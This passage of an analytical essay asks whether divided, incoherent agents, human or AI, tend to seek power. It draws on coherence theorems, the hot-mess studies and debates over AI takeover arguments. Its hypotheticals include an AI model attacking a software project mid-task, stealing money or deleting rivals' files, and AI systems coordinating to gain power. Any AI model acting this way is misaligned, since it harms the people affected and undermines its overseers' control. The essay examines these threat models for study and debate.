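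Turner's main example of a misleading count was a neural network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. Such networks learn to add, but a simple count predicts that they will fail on new problems, because almost every function that gives the right answers to the original problems gets most other sums wrong. Turner was mainly attacking a different argument, that ordinary training will produce AI systems that secretly plot against people, but the criticism applies to any forecast that treats all possible goals as equally likely. He still worried about people who deliberately turn AI systems into agents and give them large projects.

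These objections are strong against using the theorems to estimate how likely an AI is to seek power. They are weaker against the modest claim that having more options helps with most goals an agent might have. Whether a divided agent tries to gain more options depends on how its parts make decisions together.

### A committee with vetoes

Suppose a woman's mind contains three subagents. One wants to paint, one wants to look after her parents and one wants to travel. Each can veto anything that would leave it worse off. They split her savings of 30 equally, so each has 10 to spend on its own aim. A better-paid job would double the savings to 60 and give each subagent 20. All three approve, so the woman takes the job, although each wants the money for something different.

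A long trip would be worth 15 to the subagent that wants to travel, but each of the other two would lose 5. Those two veto it, even though the three together would gain 5. This woman therefore finds it easier to accumulate resources than to spend them on any one thing. The equal split matters because a subagent that expected another to take all the new money and use it to overrule the rest would have a reason to veto the job too.

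A fourth subagent might hate lying and want no share of the money. If the woman had to lie about her qualifications to get the job, this subagent would veto it, even though each of the others would gain 10. It would not object to an honest job that raised the savings to 45 and gave each of the others 15. The veto blocks only dishonest ways of gaining power. A single agent that cared enough about honesty would behave the same way.

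The AI safety researcher John Wentworth once thought that committees like this were a good general model of agents, including people. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he co-wrote, describes his earlier argument and explains why he abandoned it. He had started from agents with incomplete preferences, which have no settled preference between some pairs of options and keep whichever one they have. Such an agent might refuse to trade an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one and also refuse the opposite trade. Wentworth had argued that these gaps alone don't make an agent exploitable, and that the agent behaves like a committee of utility maximizers in which every member has a veto.

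Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, convinced him that such a committee misses chances to do better. The post gives the example of two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. So they can get stuck with mushroom if nobody offers to swap it directly for pepperoni, although both would rather have pepperoni.

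They can solve the problem by each giving up a veto. John agrees to accept anchovy in place of mushroom, and David agrees to accept pepperoni in place of anchovy. One kind of offer may come more often than the other, so they use a lottery to decide whether each concession applies. They set the odds so that they have anchovy as often as before. On average, they then have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits both. If both concessions apply, the two friends have a single ranking of pizzas and behave like one utility maximizer.

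The woman's subagents could make a similar deal about trips. Suppose there are three trips, each of which would mean a gain of 15 for a different subagent and a loss of 5 for each of the other two. The committee would reject any one trip on its own, but if it agreed to all three, each subagent would gain 15 − 5 − 5 = 5. Vetoes therefore matter less when the parts of an agent can bargain. Bargaining wouldn't help with the fourth subagent, however, if nothing the others could offer would make up for a lie.

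*Why Not Subagents?* also lists weaknesses in the new argument. Subagents that disagree about which offers are likely may find no deal that suits them all. The simple version also assumes that subagents ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they make a contract. Human minds raise a further difficulty, since no court enforces an agreement between a wish to travel and a wish to paint. Ainslie's man who watches television at midnight could make a rule and still break it.

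### Putting off a bid for power

A person with no internal veto can still fail to seek power because she keeps putting it off. Suppose a woman considering a run for leader of her union branch has a present bias that makes her value anything that isn't immediate at 60 percent of its full worth (β = 0.6 and δ = 1). The campaign would take effort worth 10 now, and she would then have influence worth 3 a year through year ten, when she retires.

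If this is her only chance, the future influence is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to her now. Running is worth −10 + 18 = 8, so she runs.

But suppose the branch holds an election every year. If she runs next year, she will have influence worth only 27, but the effort will no longer be immediate. That plan is worth 0.6 × (27 − 10) = 0.6 × 17 = 10.2, so she decides to wait. A year later, she makes the same comparison with one year less to gain:

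| Years she has waited | Value of running now | Value of running next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | −2.8 | −0.6 |

Waiting a year is always better by 2.2, because it reduces the weight of the effort from 10 to 6 and loses her only one year of influence, which counts as 1.8. After six years, even running next year no longer seems worthwhile, so she gives up without ever having run, though she wanted influence just as much throughout.

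This happens because she is naive and believes every year that she will run the next. If she foresaw her own behavior, she could reason backward from the end. After five years she wouldn't run, because running would then be worth −1. After four years she would run, because she would know that she wouldn't run later. After two or three years, she would wait until four had passed. After one year, she would therefore be choosing between running immediately, worth 6.2, and running three years later, worth 4.8. She would run, and would lose one year of influence instead of ten.

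A deadline would get her to run even if she were naive. If the branch announced that next year's election would be the last before she retired, she would still put off running this year but would run next year, because 6.2 is better than nothing. Present bias is therefore unlikely to stop people from seizing a sudden opportunity, such as a vacancy or a rival's mistake. It is more likely to stop them from gaining power that they could start building on any day.

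### Abandoned plans and changing aims

An agent that starts a plan on time may still not finish it. Suppose a man has an 80 percent chance of carrying out each step of a plan, whatever happened at the steps before. He will complete a ten-step plan only about 11 percent of the time. Other people can make a long plan easier by taking over some of the steps. If an organization promotes people by seniority, for instance, he may rise a long way just by not resigning.

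A change of aims can also end a plan, as when an ambitious politician starts to want a quiet life and leaves office. But an agent that expects its aims to change may have more reason to seek power. Suppose the robot at the fork will learn what it wants only after it has chosen whether to go through the door. If it cares about satisfying whatever goal it ends up with, going through the door is worth 2/3 to it on average and switching off is worth 1/2. A robot that already knew it would always prefer being off would switch itself off. Hobbes thought people had a similar reason to want power, because it would help them satisfy desires they don't yet have.

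Very different ends can call for the same means, so disagreement about ends is a weak obstacle to power-seeking, whether subagents disagree with each other or a person's aims change between the ages of thirty and sixty. Vetoes, postponement and abandoned plans are more effective obstacles, but they would do little to stop a divided agent that could take power in a single step today, by a method that no part of it objected to.

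## Whether more capable systems are more unified

Vetoes, postponement and abandoned plans often keep people from gaining power. They would limit an AI in the same way only if it were divided as people are, and researchers disagree about whether it would be. Omohundro thought capable systems would remove their own inconsistencies, but in 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence.

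### Pressure toward consistency

The argument for growing unity starts from waste. An agent follows a dominated strategy if another available strategy would be better in some respect it cares about and worse in none. Many writers on AI safety have argued in three steps:

1. Mathematical theorems show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility.
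2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will therefore choose as if they were maximizing expected utility.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) explained how this kind of pressure could affect a real system. She imagined an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for evening visits, which the $5 membership already allowed. The program's goals are for its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money, but it weighs them differently at each step.

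This could change if the program noticed the waste and revised its own preferences, if its makers fixed it, or if it lost out to a less wasteful program. Grace guessed that a corrected agent would usually want much the same things as before but pursue them more effectively. She compared an inconsistent agent to a company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities. The company tries to expand into textiles one week and to cut everything outside its main business the next, so it makes little progress toward either goal.

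Training can have a similar effect. Developers often train AI agents by having them attempt a task many times and rewarding success. An agent that writes a program and then deletes half of it will usually earn less reward than one that finishes the job, so training should favor execution coherence even if developers don't intend it to. Customers also prefer agents that complete their tasks.

### Whether only maximizers can avoid exploitation

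In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley denied the first step of the argument. The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent acts as an expected-utility maximizer exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** Given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
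- **Independence:** If it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- **Continuity:** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The theorem doesn't mention exploitation. Thornley found that the other theorems people cite either concern only an agent's beliefs or assume that its preferences are complete and transitive. Connecting exploitation to maximization therefore requires a further argument that any agent that breaks one of the four conditions can be exploited. Thornley focused on completeness because the most careful such arguments for the other three conditions assume it.

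Suppose a woman is offered a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither, she has a gap in her preferences, much like the agent that refused to trade an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one or a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one.

A trader might try to exploit this gap. The woman starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps both for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, so she has lost a dollar. But her preferences didn't require the second swap, and she could have avoided the loss by following a simple rule of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. The rule doesn't conflict with her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley showed that it protects an agent from every trap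 of this kind without making it act against its preferences. His proof assumes that the agent's definite preferences are transitive, that it knows what offers are coming and that it can predict its own later choices.

Some readers objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, but his example still refutes the claim that only a maximizer can avoid exploitation. It is less reassuring about whether agents will seek power. An agent that follows his rule remembers what it has given up, looks ahead and doesn't waste resources, and it could clearly prefer more computing power even if it can't rank eggs and albums. Soares's objection also still applies, because gaps in an agent's preferences may make it miss chances to do better even if nobody can exploit them.

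The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a different objection, which Grace set out before answering it. He pointed out that any behavior at all maximizes some utility function. Imagine a robot that only twitches on the floor. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the robot's next action. Its utility function could be

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

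The robot gets the highest possible score at every moment, so it is a perfect maximizer, but it has no use for money or allies. An AI can therefore maximize expected utility without pursuing goals in any ordinary sense. Shah accepted that people might build goal-directed AI for other reasons, but he argued that the mathematics alone doesn't show that they will.

Grace replied that an agent's internal preferences matter as well as its behavior. She imagined two couples in parked cars, one enjoying a conversation and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably settle their disagreement and drive off. Similarly, a robot has a reason to change if it twitches because its preferences conflict, but not if it simply wants to twitch. Grace thought an AI was likely to start with more ordinary preferences, such as for money or points, and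 to get better at satisfying them as it became more consistent.

She conceded she didn't know how strong this pressure would be. It hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, but it might work faster on AI, because developers can retrain a model that wastes effort, whereas people can't easily revise their preferences. The argument is a reason to expect AI systems to become somewhat more unified, but we can't tell from it how much or how quickly they will.

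### Ranking intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein first tested the hot mess theory with a survey. Four volunteers together listed 60 entities: AI models, nonhuman organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The raters all had or were working toward doctorates, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. He didn't tell them his hypothesis.

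Within each category, the more intelligent the first group ranked an entity, the less coherent the second group tended to rank it. The raters also considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The raters mostly agreed about intelligence, but their rankings of coherence often differed widely. This may be partly because the instructions described coherence in several ways: how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behavior, how consistent its goals were, and how far it avoided undermining itself. A thermostat would do well on all of these, but a large company could do well on the last, because its departments cooperate, and badly on the first, because it makes hundreds of products for different reasons.

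Sohl-Dickstein suggested another explanation, that people may mistake a plan they don't understand for confusion. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand fewer of the crows' actions. He described the survey as a pilot experiment. It is weak evidence about AI because it records the impressions of eleven people with similar backgrounds, who ranked models that are now several years old.

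### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Sohl-Dickstein and several other researchers then measured the behavior of AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

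error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three models each try it four times:

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 13, 15, 15 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 0.06 |
| B | 7, 9, 13, 15 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 0.91 |
| C | 9, 9, 11, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Model A makes nearly the same mistake every time, as a system with the wrong goal might. Model B errs in different directions. Model C is by far the most accurate, but it has the highest error-incoherence because its small error is all variance.

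Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions on topics such as self-preservation. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on probabilities instead of distances.

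Their clearest finding was that, on every type of task, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. For example, when they asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about disconnection, it gave a different response on nearly every attempt.

The effect of model size was less regular. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers called the latter trend noisy.

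They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As they made these models larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which means the models learned where the lowest point was faster than they learned to move toward it reliably. If more advanced AI developed in the same way, it would tend to have the goal its developers intended but pursue it erratically.

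Some changes made errors more consistent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced it much more, because random mistakes partly cancel out. Averaging is hard to use when an agent acts in the outside world, because actions such as deleting a file can't be repeated and averaged.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example was an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They made an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing. Their own tasks had clear and accurate targets. They expected that a more capable model might consistently pursue a badly chosen target, so bias would account for most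 of the error.

### Objections to the measure

Critics objected that error-incoherence has little to do with whether an agent is unified. Model C, for example, has the highest possible score but is the most reliable of the three. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer would score zero. The researchers accepted that their first summary had caused confusion and revised it to clarify that the measure describes only the make-up of a model's errors.

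The measure also compares separate runs, so it doesn't show whether an agent follows a plan within a single run. Suppose an agent methodically steals money in one run and methodically deletes its rivals' files in the next. Variance is high because the outcomes are very different, but the agent followed a single plan throughout each run. An agent can therefore have high error-incoherence and still be as unified as Carlsmith's argument needs.

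Another objection is that models reason longer about harder questions, and harder questions may produce more scattered mistakes however long a model thinks. Hägele and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing attempts at the same question. Longer attempts still had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same. Critics replied that a short line of reasoning might support only one plausible answer to a question, while longer ones might support several. The pattern could then come from the questions rather than from any tendency of models to become less coherent as they think.

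It is also unclear how much the experiment with small models reveals about goals. The smaller models missed the lowest point because they were bad at imitating the program, not because they were aiming somewhere else. Similarly, a person with poor eyesight might always throw a dart to the left of the board while still aiming at it.

The models in the study were among the most advanced in the summer of 2025, and companies have since replaced them with much more capable ones. The exact results may no longer hold, but the distinction between how many errors a model makes and how consistent those errors are still matters. If an agent's chance of completing each step of a ten-step plan rises from 80 to 99 percent, its chance of finishing the plan rises from about 11 to about 90 percent. Its execution coherence has improved greatly, even if every remaining failure is random.

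### Consistency of preferences

A model can have consistent preferences even if it makes inconsistent errors. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The choices were surprisingly consistent, and more so in larger models. This suggests that as AI systems improve, a single ranking may describe more of their choices, as Omohundro expected.

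A stricter test gave less orderly results. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) turned each of 100 outcomes from that study into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best. One ladder ran from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to a person feeling happier than ever before. When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they ranked them correctly 97.3 percent of the time.

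The researchers then compared every step with a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. A model that prefers more happiness to less should choose happiness over saving the alligator at least as often as the amount of happiness increases. If it prefers mild happiness to saving the alligator, but saving the alligator to ordinary happiness, its preferences are circular, because it also prefers ordinary happiness to mild happiness. The model GLM-4.5 made two such reversals on the happiness ladder.

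On average, models kept to the right order from start to finish in only 59.5 percent of such comparisons. Their choices usually became more favorable as the steps improved, so they weren't random. Chance may explain some of the reversals, since the alligator example used only 20 trials at each step.

| Model | Choices in the right order |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% and 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5, after further training | 70.7% and 79.5% |
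| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% and 58.6% |
| Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters | 60.0% |
| GLM-4.5, before further training | 10.1% |

Where the table gives two figures, the researchers tested two configurations of the model. Size alone didn't determine the results, since the small Llama model did slightly better than GPT-5.4. Further training seems to matter more. The base version of GLM-4.5 had learned to continue text but hadn't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a presentation of *Incoherent Values?*, the researchers suggested that a base model can take on many possible characters and that later training selects among them. They also found that models generally became more consistent when they reasoned before choosing.

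That last result need not conflict with the finding that errors became less consistent as reasoning grew longer. Hägele and colleagues saw this increase in error-incoherence when a model happened to reason for longer than usual, which may be a sign that it was struggling. Giving models a larger budget for reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence.

### Condemning an action and doing it anyway

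A more direct sign of division would be a model that acts against its own judgment. For example, a model might plan and carry out an attack on someone's software project to help it finish a task, but answer that such an attack would be harmful when its developers ask about it in a separate conversation.

This would resemble akrasia, or weakness of will. A man who starts another episode at midnight also gives the right answer if asked whether he should go to bed. But akrasia requires holding that judgment while acting against it. The model gives its answer in a separate conversation, so the answer doesn't show that it makes the same judgment during the attack. The model may be more like Aristotle's drunk man, who recites verses without understanding them.

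The comparison also fails if the model thinks the attack is harmful but still worth it. A person can tell a lie she believes will hurt someone without any weakness of will, because she cares more about what she will gain. The model's answer also might not express a judgment that usually guides its actions, since training can teach a model to describe an action as harmful without making it equally reluctant to perform it.

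Akrasia usually makes people worse at carrying out their plans, but this model completes its attack. In this respect it is closer to the man who pursues a feud for ten years after coming to see it as foolish. If a model said one thing and did another, that would be evidence of division, but this kind of division wouldn't stop it from acting effectively.

### Unity within a task and across tasks

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized the argument that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He thought it treated a vague conceptual argument as a proof and assumed that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers had found models to be much more psychologically complex, and he cited their work on introspection and on the different personas a model can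 adopt. He still took seriously a more moderate version, in which power-seeking is a real risk but not inevitable.

His description fits the view that a base model can take on many characters. It is a good objection to the assumption that every capable AI must be a maximizer with one goal. But a complicated mind can still concentrate on one thing, as when a person with many moods and interests spends a year building a house.

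Critics of the essay replied that an AI capable of very ambitious projects would have to be good at finding whatever means worked, including gaining power. Others answered that this depends on how training shapes the AI. A programming agent might understand that taking over the world would give it more computers, and still write the software it was asked for without considering a takeover. Similarly, Carlsmith's electrical grid system never considers seeking more power for itself.

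Training and markets may favor some kinds of unity more than others. An agent that abandons projects halfway through gets less reward in training and loses customers once it is sold, so developers have strong reasons to improve its execution coherence. They have less reason to give it one goal that lasts from project to project. A company that uses an agent to design a bridge doesn't need it to have the same goal it had last week, when it was translating a novel.

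An AI could therefore be more unified than most people while it works on one project, but less unified from one project to the next. A person carries her debts, friendships and ambitions from one job to another, while an AI model can work for thousands of customers at once, with different instructions from each. This lack of unity across projects would make a bid for power that spans many of them less likely. It would do less to prevent a bid that began and ended within a single long project, and Carlsmith's version of the argument requires only enough unity for that.

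## What the human case shows about the charge

People can be consistent within one project but inconsistent from one project to the next, and many such people gain a good deal of power. Some writers use this fact to defend the power-seeking argument, and others to attack it.

### The unified planner is not human

One defense is that a model can't be anthropomorphic if it doesn't describe humans:

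1. A description of AI is anthropomorphic only if it gives AI a feature that humans have.
2. The power-seeking argument describes AI as a unified planner.
3. Humans are not unified planners.
4. The power-seeking argument is therefore not anthropomorphic.

The evidence for premise 3 is good, since people often contradict themselves and abandon their plans. But unity is a matter of degree, and a woman who spends twelve years training as a surgeon comes much closer to the unified-planner model than a cat does.

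Premise 2 is true of Omohundro's version of the argument, in which AI becomes a consistent maximizer, but not of Carlsmith's, which needs only a system that makes plans in some situations and carries them out. People do this whenever they take a trip, so Carlsmith's version does give AI a human feature. That is a mistake only if AI lacks the feature. For example, it isn't anthropomorphic to say that a factory robot has an arm, because the robot does have one.

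Carlsmith argued that AI companies are trying to build systems that can design and run a scientific experiment or finish a week-long coding project, tasks that require planning and following through. He added that some of the features he worries about could arise by accident. For example, an AI that learns to avoid causing harm might count harm in the distant future, and so look much further ahead than its developers intended.

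Premise 1 matters most, and it is doubtful because people can also project an idealized version of themselves. Suppose a man shouts at his cat, and a week later the cat knocks over a vase in front of his guests. He decides the cat was waiting for the moment that would embarrass him most. Few people plan revenge so patiently, but he is still treating the cat as a person.

People seem to idealize their own unity. The New England gym members overestimated how often they would exercise, and Korsgaard thought people see themselves as more than their desires when they deliberate. Drexler's point that rational-agent models began as idealizations of people adds to the suspicion.

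None of this shows that any particular writer on AI made the mistake. But it suggests a more accurate premise, that a description is anthropomorphic only if it gives AI a feature that humans have or like to think they have. Under that premise, it is no longer a defense to say that humans aren't unified planners, because people may well like to think they are.

However, where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Before criticizing the case, Grace outlined it and listed reasons to expect goal-directed AI that don't depend on AI resembling people. For example, goal-directed behavior is valuable to customers, and training might produce it by accident. These reasons could be good even if the first people to imagine such an AI based it on themselves.

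The reasons for expecting AI to be a unified planner could also be bad even if the charge of anthropomorphism fails. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) objected that acting only in pursuit of a well-defined goal is "an extremely strong constraint" on a system, and should become harder to satisfy as the system grows more complex. If humans don't satisfy it, proponents of the model can't cite them as an example of an intelligent agent that does.

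The drive version of the charge doesn't depend on whether humans are unified planners, because even divided humans may well have evolved urges to survive and dominate. Proponents of the risk arguments can still reply that power is useful, but that reply doesn't depend on whether humans are unified either.

### Power-seeking needs little unity

Another argument uses human disunity to reach a more worrying conclusion:

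1. Humans have little unity.
2. Many humans seek power anyway.
3. Power-seeking therefore requires little unity.
4. Whatever leads divided humans to seek power would also lead a divided AI to seek it.
5. A divided AI would therefore be likely to seek power.

Several LessWrong readers made a similar argument in reply to Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory. He had suggested that if more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, a superhuman AI is unlikely to pursue a goal its makers didn't intend.

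The pseudonymous writer gwern replied with a parody in which some amoebas worry that a human in charge of a food factory will wipe them out with bleach and soap. Their survey finds that more intelligent creatures tend to be less coherent, so they conclude that humans are too much of a hot mess to be a threat. But people kill amoebas whenever they clean a sink, usually without knowing it.

Gwern argues that the hot mess theory is reassuring only if an agent has to be more coherent than its victims to harm them, which gwern considers obviously false. The survey's raters ranked the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet Congress passes laws that everyone else has to obey. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) called gwern's comment a sufficient refutation of the 2023 post. RobertM added that if the survey showed anything interesting, it was that coherence,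 as the raters understood it, is unrelated to an agent's ability to harm others.

The parody is good evidence that an incoherent agent can be dangerous, but Sohl-Dickstein's argument didn't assume otherwise. He doubted that AI would steadily pursue the wrong goal, and thought harm resembling an industrial accident was more likely. Amoebas killed by bleach poured down a drain are more like victims of such an accident, because the person pouring it isn't trying to gain power over them. The parody is therefore poor evidence that an incoherent agent will try to become more powerful.

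Other replies dealt more directly with power-seeking. The AI safety researcher Lauro Langosco wrote that people may be a hot mess, but they build roads and helicopters, which would be very unlikely to arise by accident. He thought it more useful to ask how much a system influences its environment than how coherent it is. Another commenter wrote that AI wouldn't have to be extremely coherent to kill or confine people, because "human levels of coherence will do fine". A third imagined giving a random person, or Congress, the power to achieve almost anything, and expected that either would pursue instrumental goals effectively.

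One reply included a rough formula. Its author suggested that the usual arguments about AI risk survive if people replace intelligence with

general competence = intelligence × coherence

Suppose an agent's general competence is its intelligence multiplied by its coherence. An agent with an intelligence of 10 and a coherence of 0.9 has a competence of 9, while one with an intelligence of 100 and a coherence of only 0.3 has a competence of 30. So incoherence would make AI less capable overall only if coherence fell faster than intelligence rose, and gwern asked how anyone could measure whether that happens.

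Multiplication makes sense for work whose results add up. A clerk who wastes half of every day can still answer half the letters. But a bid for power often requires every step to succeed, so a rebel who loses interest after planning six-tenths of a coup doesn't gain a proportional share of power.

### Unity within a single project

Premise 1, that humans have little unity, describes their lives as a whole more accurately than their individual projects. A commenter on RobertM's post distinguished two kinds of coherence that help explain why. Relative coherence is how well an agent coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements could achieve. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together.

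Google was probably more coherent in the relative sense when it had fewer than ten employees. It now has many more people who can work at cross-purposes, but it can also do far more. Similarly, an infant has only a few possible actions and uses them fairly well to get food and sleep. An adult may take up acrobatics without ever connecting it to the rest of her life. The commenter thought people could get better at each of their projects without a "grand project" that they all served.

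One of the original replies to Sohl-Dickstein used an oak tree to make a related point. The tree seems coherent because a simple description covers most of what it does. But if someone put it in a box with a lever that dispensed water, it wouldn't pull the lever when it needed water.

Gaining power depends mainly on absolute coherence. A woman who builds up a construction company has to coordinate banks, suppliers and workers for years. Meanwhile, she may ruin her health and quarrel with the sister whose approval she wants most. People like her are evidence that an agent can gain power without a single ranking of everything it cares about. But they still have to be able to hold one project together, and Carlsmith's version of the argument requires that ability too.

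### Whether powerful people are more unified

Premises 1 and 2 might also be about different people. If the humans who gain the most power are much more unified than the rest, their success doesn't show that divided agents can gain that much power.

A commenter on LessWrong argued that people who gain power are more unified than others. In the commenter's view, people tend to accumulate power steadily if they care only about resources, have no self-destructive vices and will sacrifice any value that gets in the way. On a smaller scale, people tend to achieve long-term goals if they are clear about them and pursue them doggedly, but not if they switch between passions every day. The commenter had not yet gathered research to support these claims.

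Another commenter was doubtful, arguing that very few people seem to be trying to maximize the resources they will control when they die, and that those few don't seem to control most of the world's resources. People who care somewhat about wealth do control a large share of it. But the commenter saw no sign that people who care about nothing else end up with much more than people who also make time for leisure, such as golf.

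Research on self-control and consistency gives the first commenter some support. Dutch people who made more consistent choices tended to be wealthier, and AT&T managers with a strong desire for power tended to rise further if they also showed restraint. But a person can be consistent or restrained without caring about only one thing.

Both commenters could be partly right, depending on how many steps it takes to gain power. Suppose 10,000 people want power. Of these, 100 are steady and have a 95 percent chance of completing each step, while the other 9,900 have a 70 percent chance.

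| Steps to the top | Steady people who succeed | Other people who succeed | Steady people's share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 280 | 18% |
| 20 | 36 | 8 | 82% |

Steady people make up only 1 percent of those who start. If reaching the top takes ten steps, they are much more likely to succeed than anyone else, but most of the people who get there are still ordinary. If it takes twenty steps, most of the people who get there are steady. An AI that had to gain power slowly, over many steps, would therefore need to be more unified than one that could gain it in a few.

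Studying only those who succeed can be misleading. One critic noticed this problem in Sohl-Dickstein's survey of organizations. An organization can become well known because it is intelligent or because it is coherent, so famous organizations that lack one quality will tend to have the other. Similarly, a biographer who studied only tycoons might find that the most brilliant were the least disciplined, but she would be wrong to conclude that discipline doesn't help people get rich.

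### Motives that do the work of unity

The argument depends most on premise 4, that whatever leads divided humans to seek power would also lead a divided AI to seek it. People may have inherited a desire for status that AI lacks, and such a desire can partly make up for their lack of unity.

A man who never plans his career but always enjoys being admired can still gain power, because his desire for admiration influences every choice. At twenty-five he takes the job with the grander title, at forty he agrees to chair a committee, and at fifty-five he lets his friends talk him into running for mayor. Each time he does whatever appeals to him at that moment. An AI that planned as little as he does, but had no such desire, might not gain any power.

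The studies of human motives offer some support for premise 4, since people seem to seek power mainly because it is useful, and it could be useful to an AI too. The studies found only a weak desire for power when it had no practical use, but an experiment in which people pay a few pence can't show how much a desire for respect influences someone over forty years.

An AI might also acquire a taste for power without inheriting one. Thorstad described an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also developed the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This resembles Mill's account of how people come to want money for itself, and the agent didn't need to be a unified planner to make the same change.

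Thorstad thought such examples revealed little about advanced AI because many involve very simple systems. He argued that AI systems, much like humans, should become less likely to learn the wrong goal as they become more capable and encounter a wider range of situations. But some humans still become misers despite encountering a very wide range of situations.

### Power through groups

Much human power also belongs to groups, which can provide unity that their members lack. A minister who forgets appointments and changes her mind overnight may still govern effectively if her staff keep her diary, draft her bills and remind her what she promised. Her success would show that gaining and using power requires a good deal of unity, but that one person doesn't have to supply all of it. This counts against premise 3, that power-seeking requires little unity.

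Gwern's example of Congress, a powerful group with very little unity, is better evidence that a divided group can hold power than that it can acquire it. The Constitution gave Congress most of its power, so Congress didn't have to plan a way to gain it.

A divided AI might get the same kind of help as the minister. Carlsmith considered cases in which several AI systems seek power together, either because they share long-term goals or because they want different things and make a deal that benefits each of them. Copies of one model are more likely to share goals, but each might still want power for itself, like clones of a selfish person.

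He noted that a single copy doesn't face this problem, because it is "coordinated with itself" by default. This may be too optimistic if the agent is divided. The woman who kept putting off her campaign to lead the union branch had nobody else to coordinate with but still failed to cooperate with her later self.

### Most people want only modest power

Critics can draw a more reassuring conclusion from human behavior. Thorstad thought that most normal people find the prospect of world domination "rather unappealing". If AI had similarly mixed motives, it might be moderate too:

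1. Most people seek only modest power.
2. They are moderate because of what they want, not because they lack the opportunity to gain more.
3. AI systems will have similarly mixed motives.
4. Most AI systems will therefore seek only modest power.
5. If most AI systems seek only modest power, humanity will not lose control of its future.
6. Humanity will therefore not lose control of its future to AI.

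Thorstad argued only that the leading arguments don't establish that AI would seek catastrophic amounts of power. He could be right even if some of these premises are false. But the human case would have to support all of them to show that AI is safe.

There is good evidence for premise 1, since most American workers don't want to lead and very few Americans run for office. But a person can have scruples about how she gets power and still want a lot of it. One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that refusing to murder anyone would hardly hinder a person whose goal was to get very rich. Similarly, Thorstad's unwillingness to rob a bank leaves him free to make as much money as he can honestly. A person's values support premise 1 only if they limit how much power she wants as well as how she is willing to get it.

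### Motive and opportunity

The argument depends most on premise 2, that people are moderate because of what they want. Carlsmith argued that good behavior in everyday life depends on both motives and options. Parents teach children that crime is wrong, and society also makes crime difficult and unlikely to succeed. For example, someone might have a fair chance of getting away with robbing the local drugstore, but the risk of failure still affects her decision.

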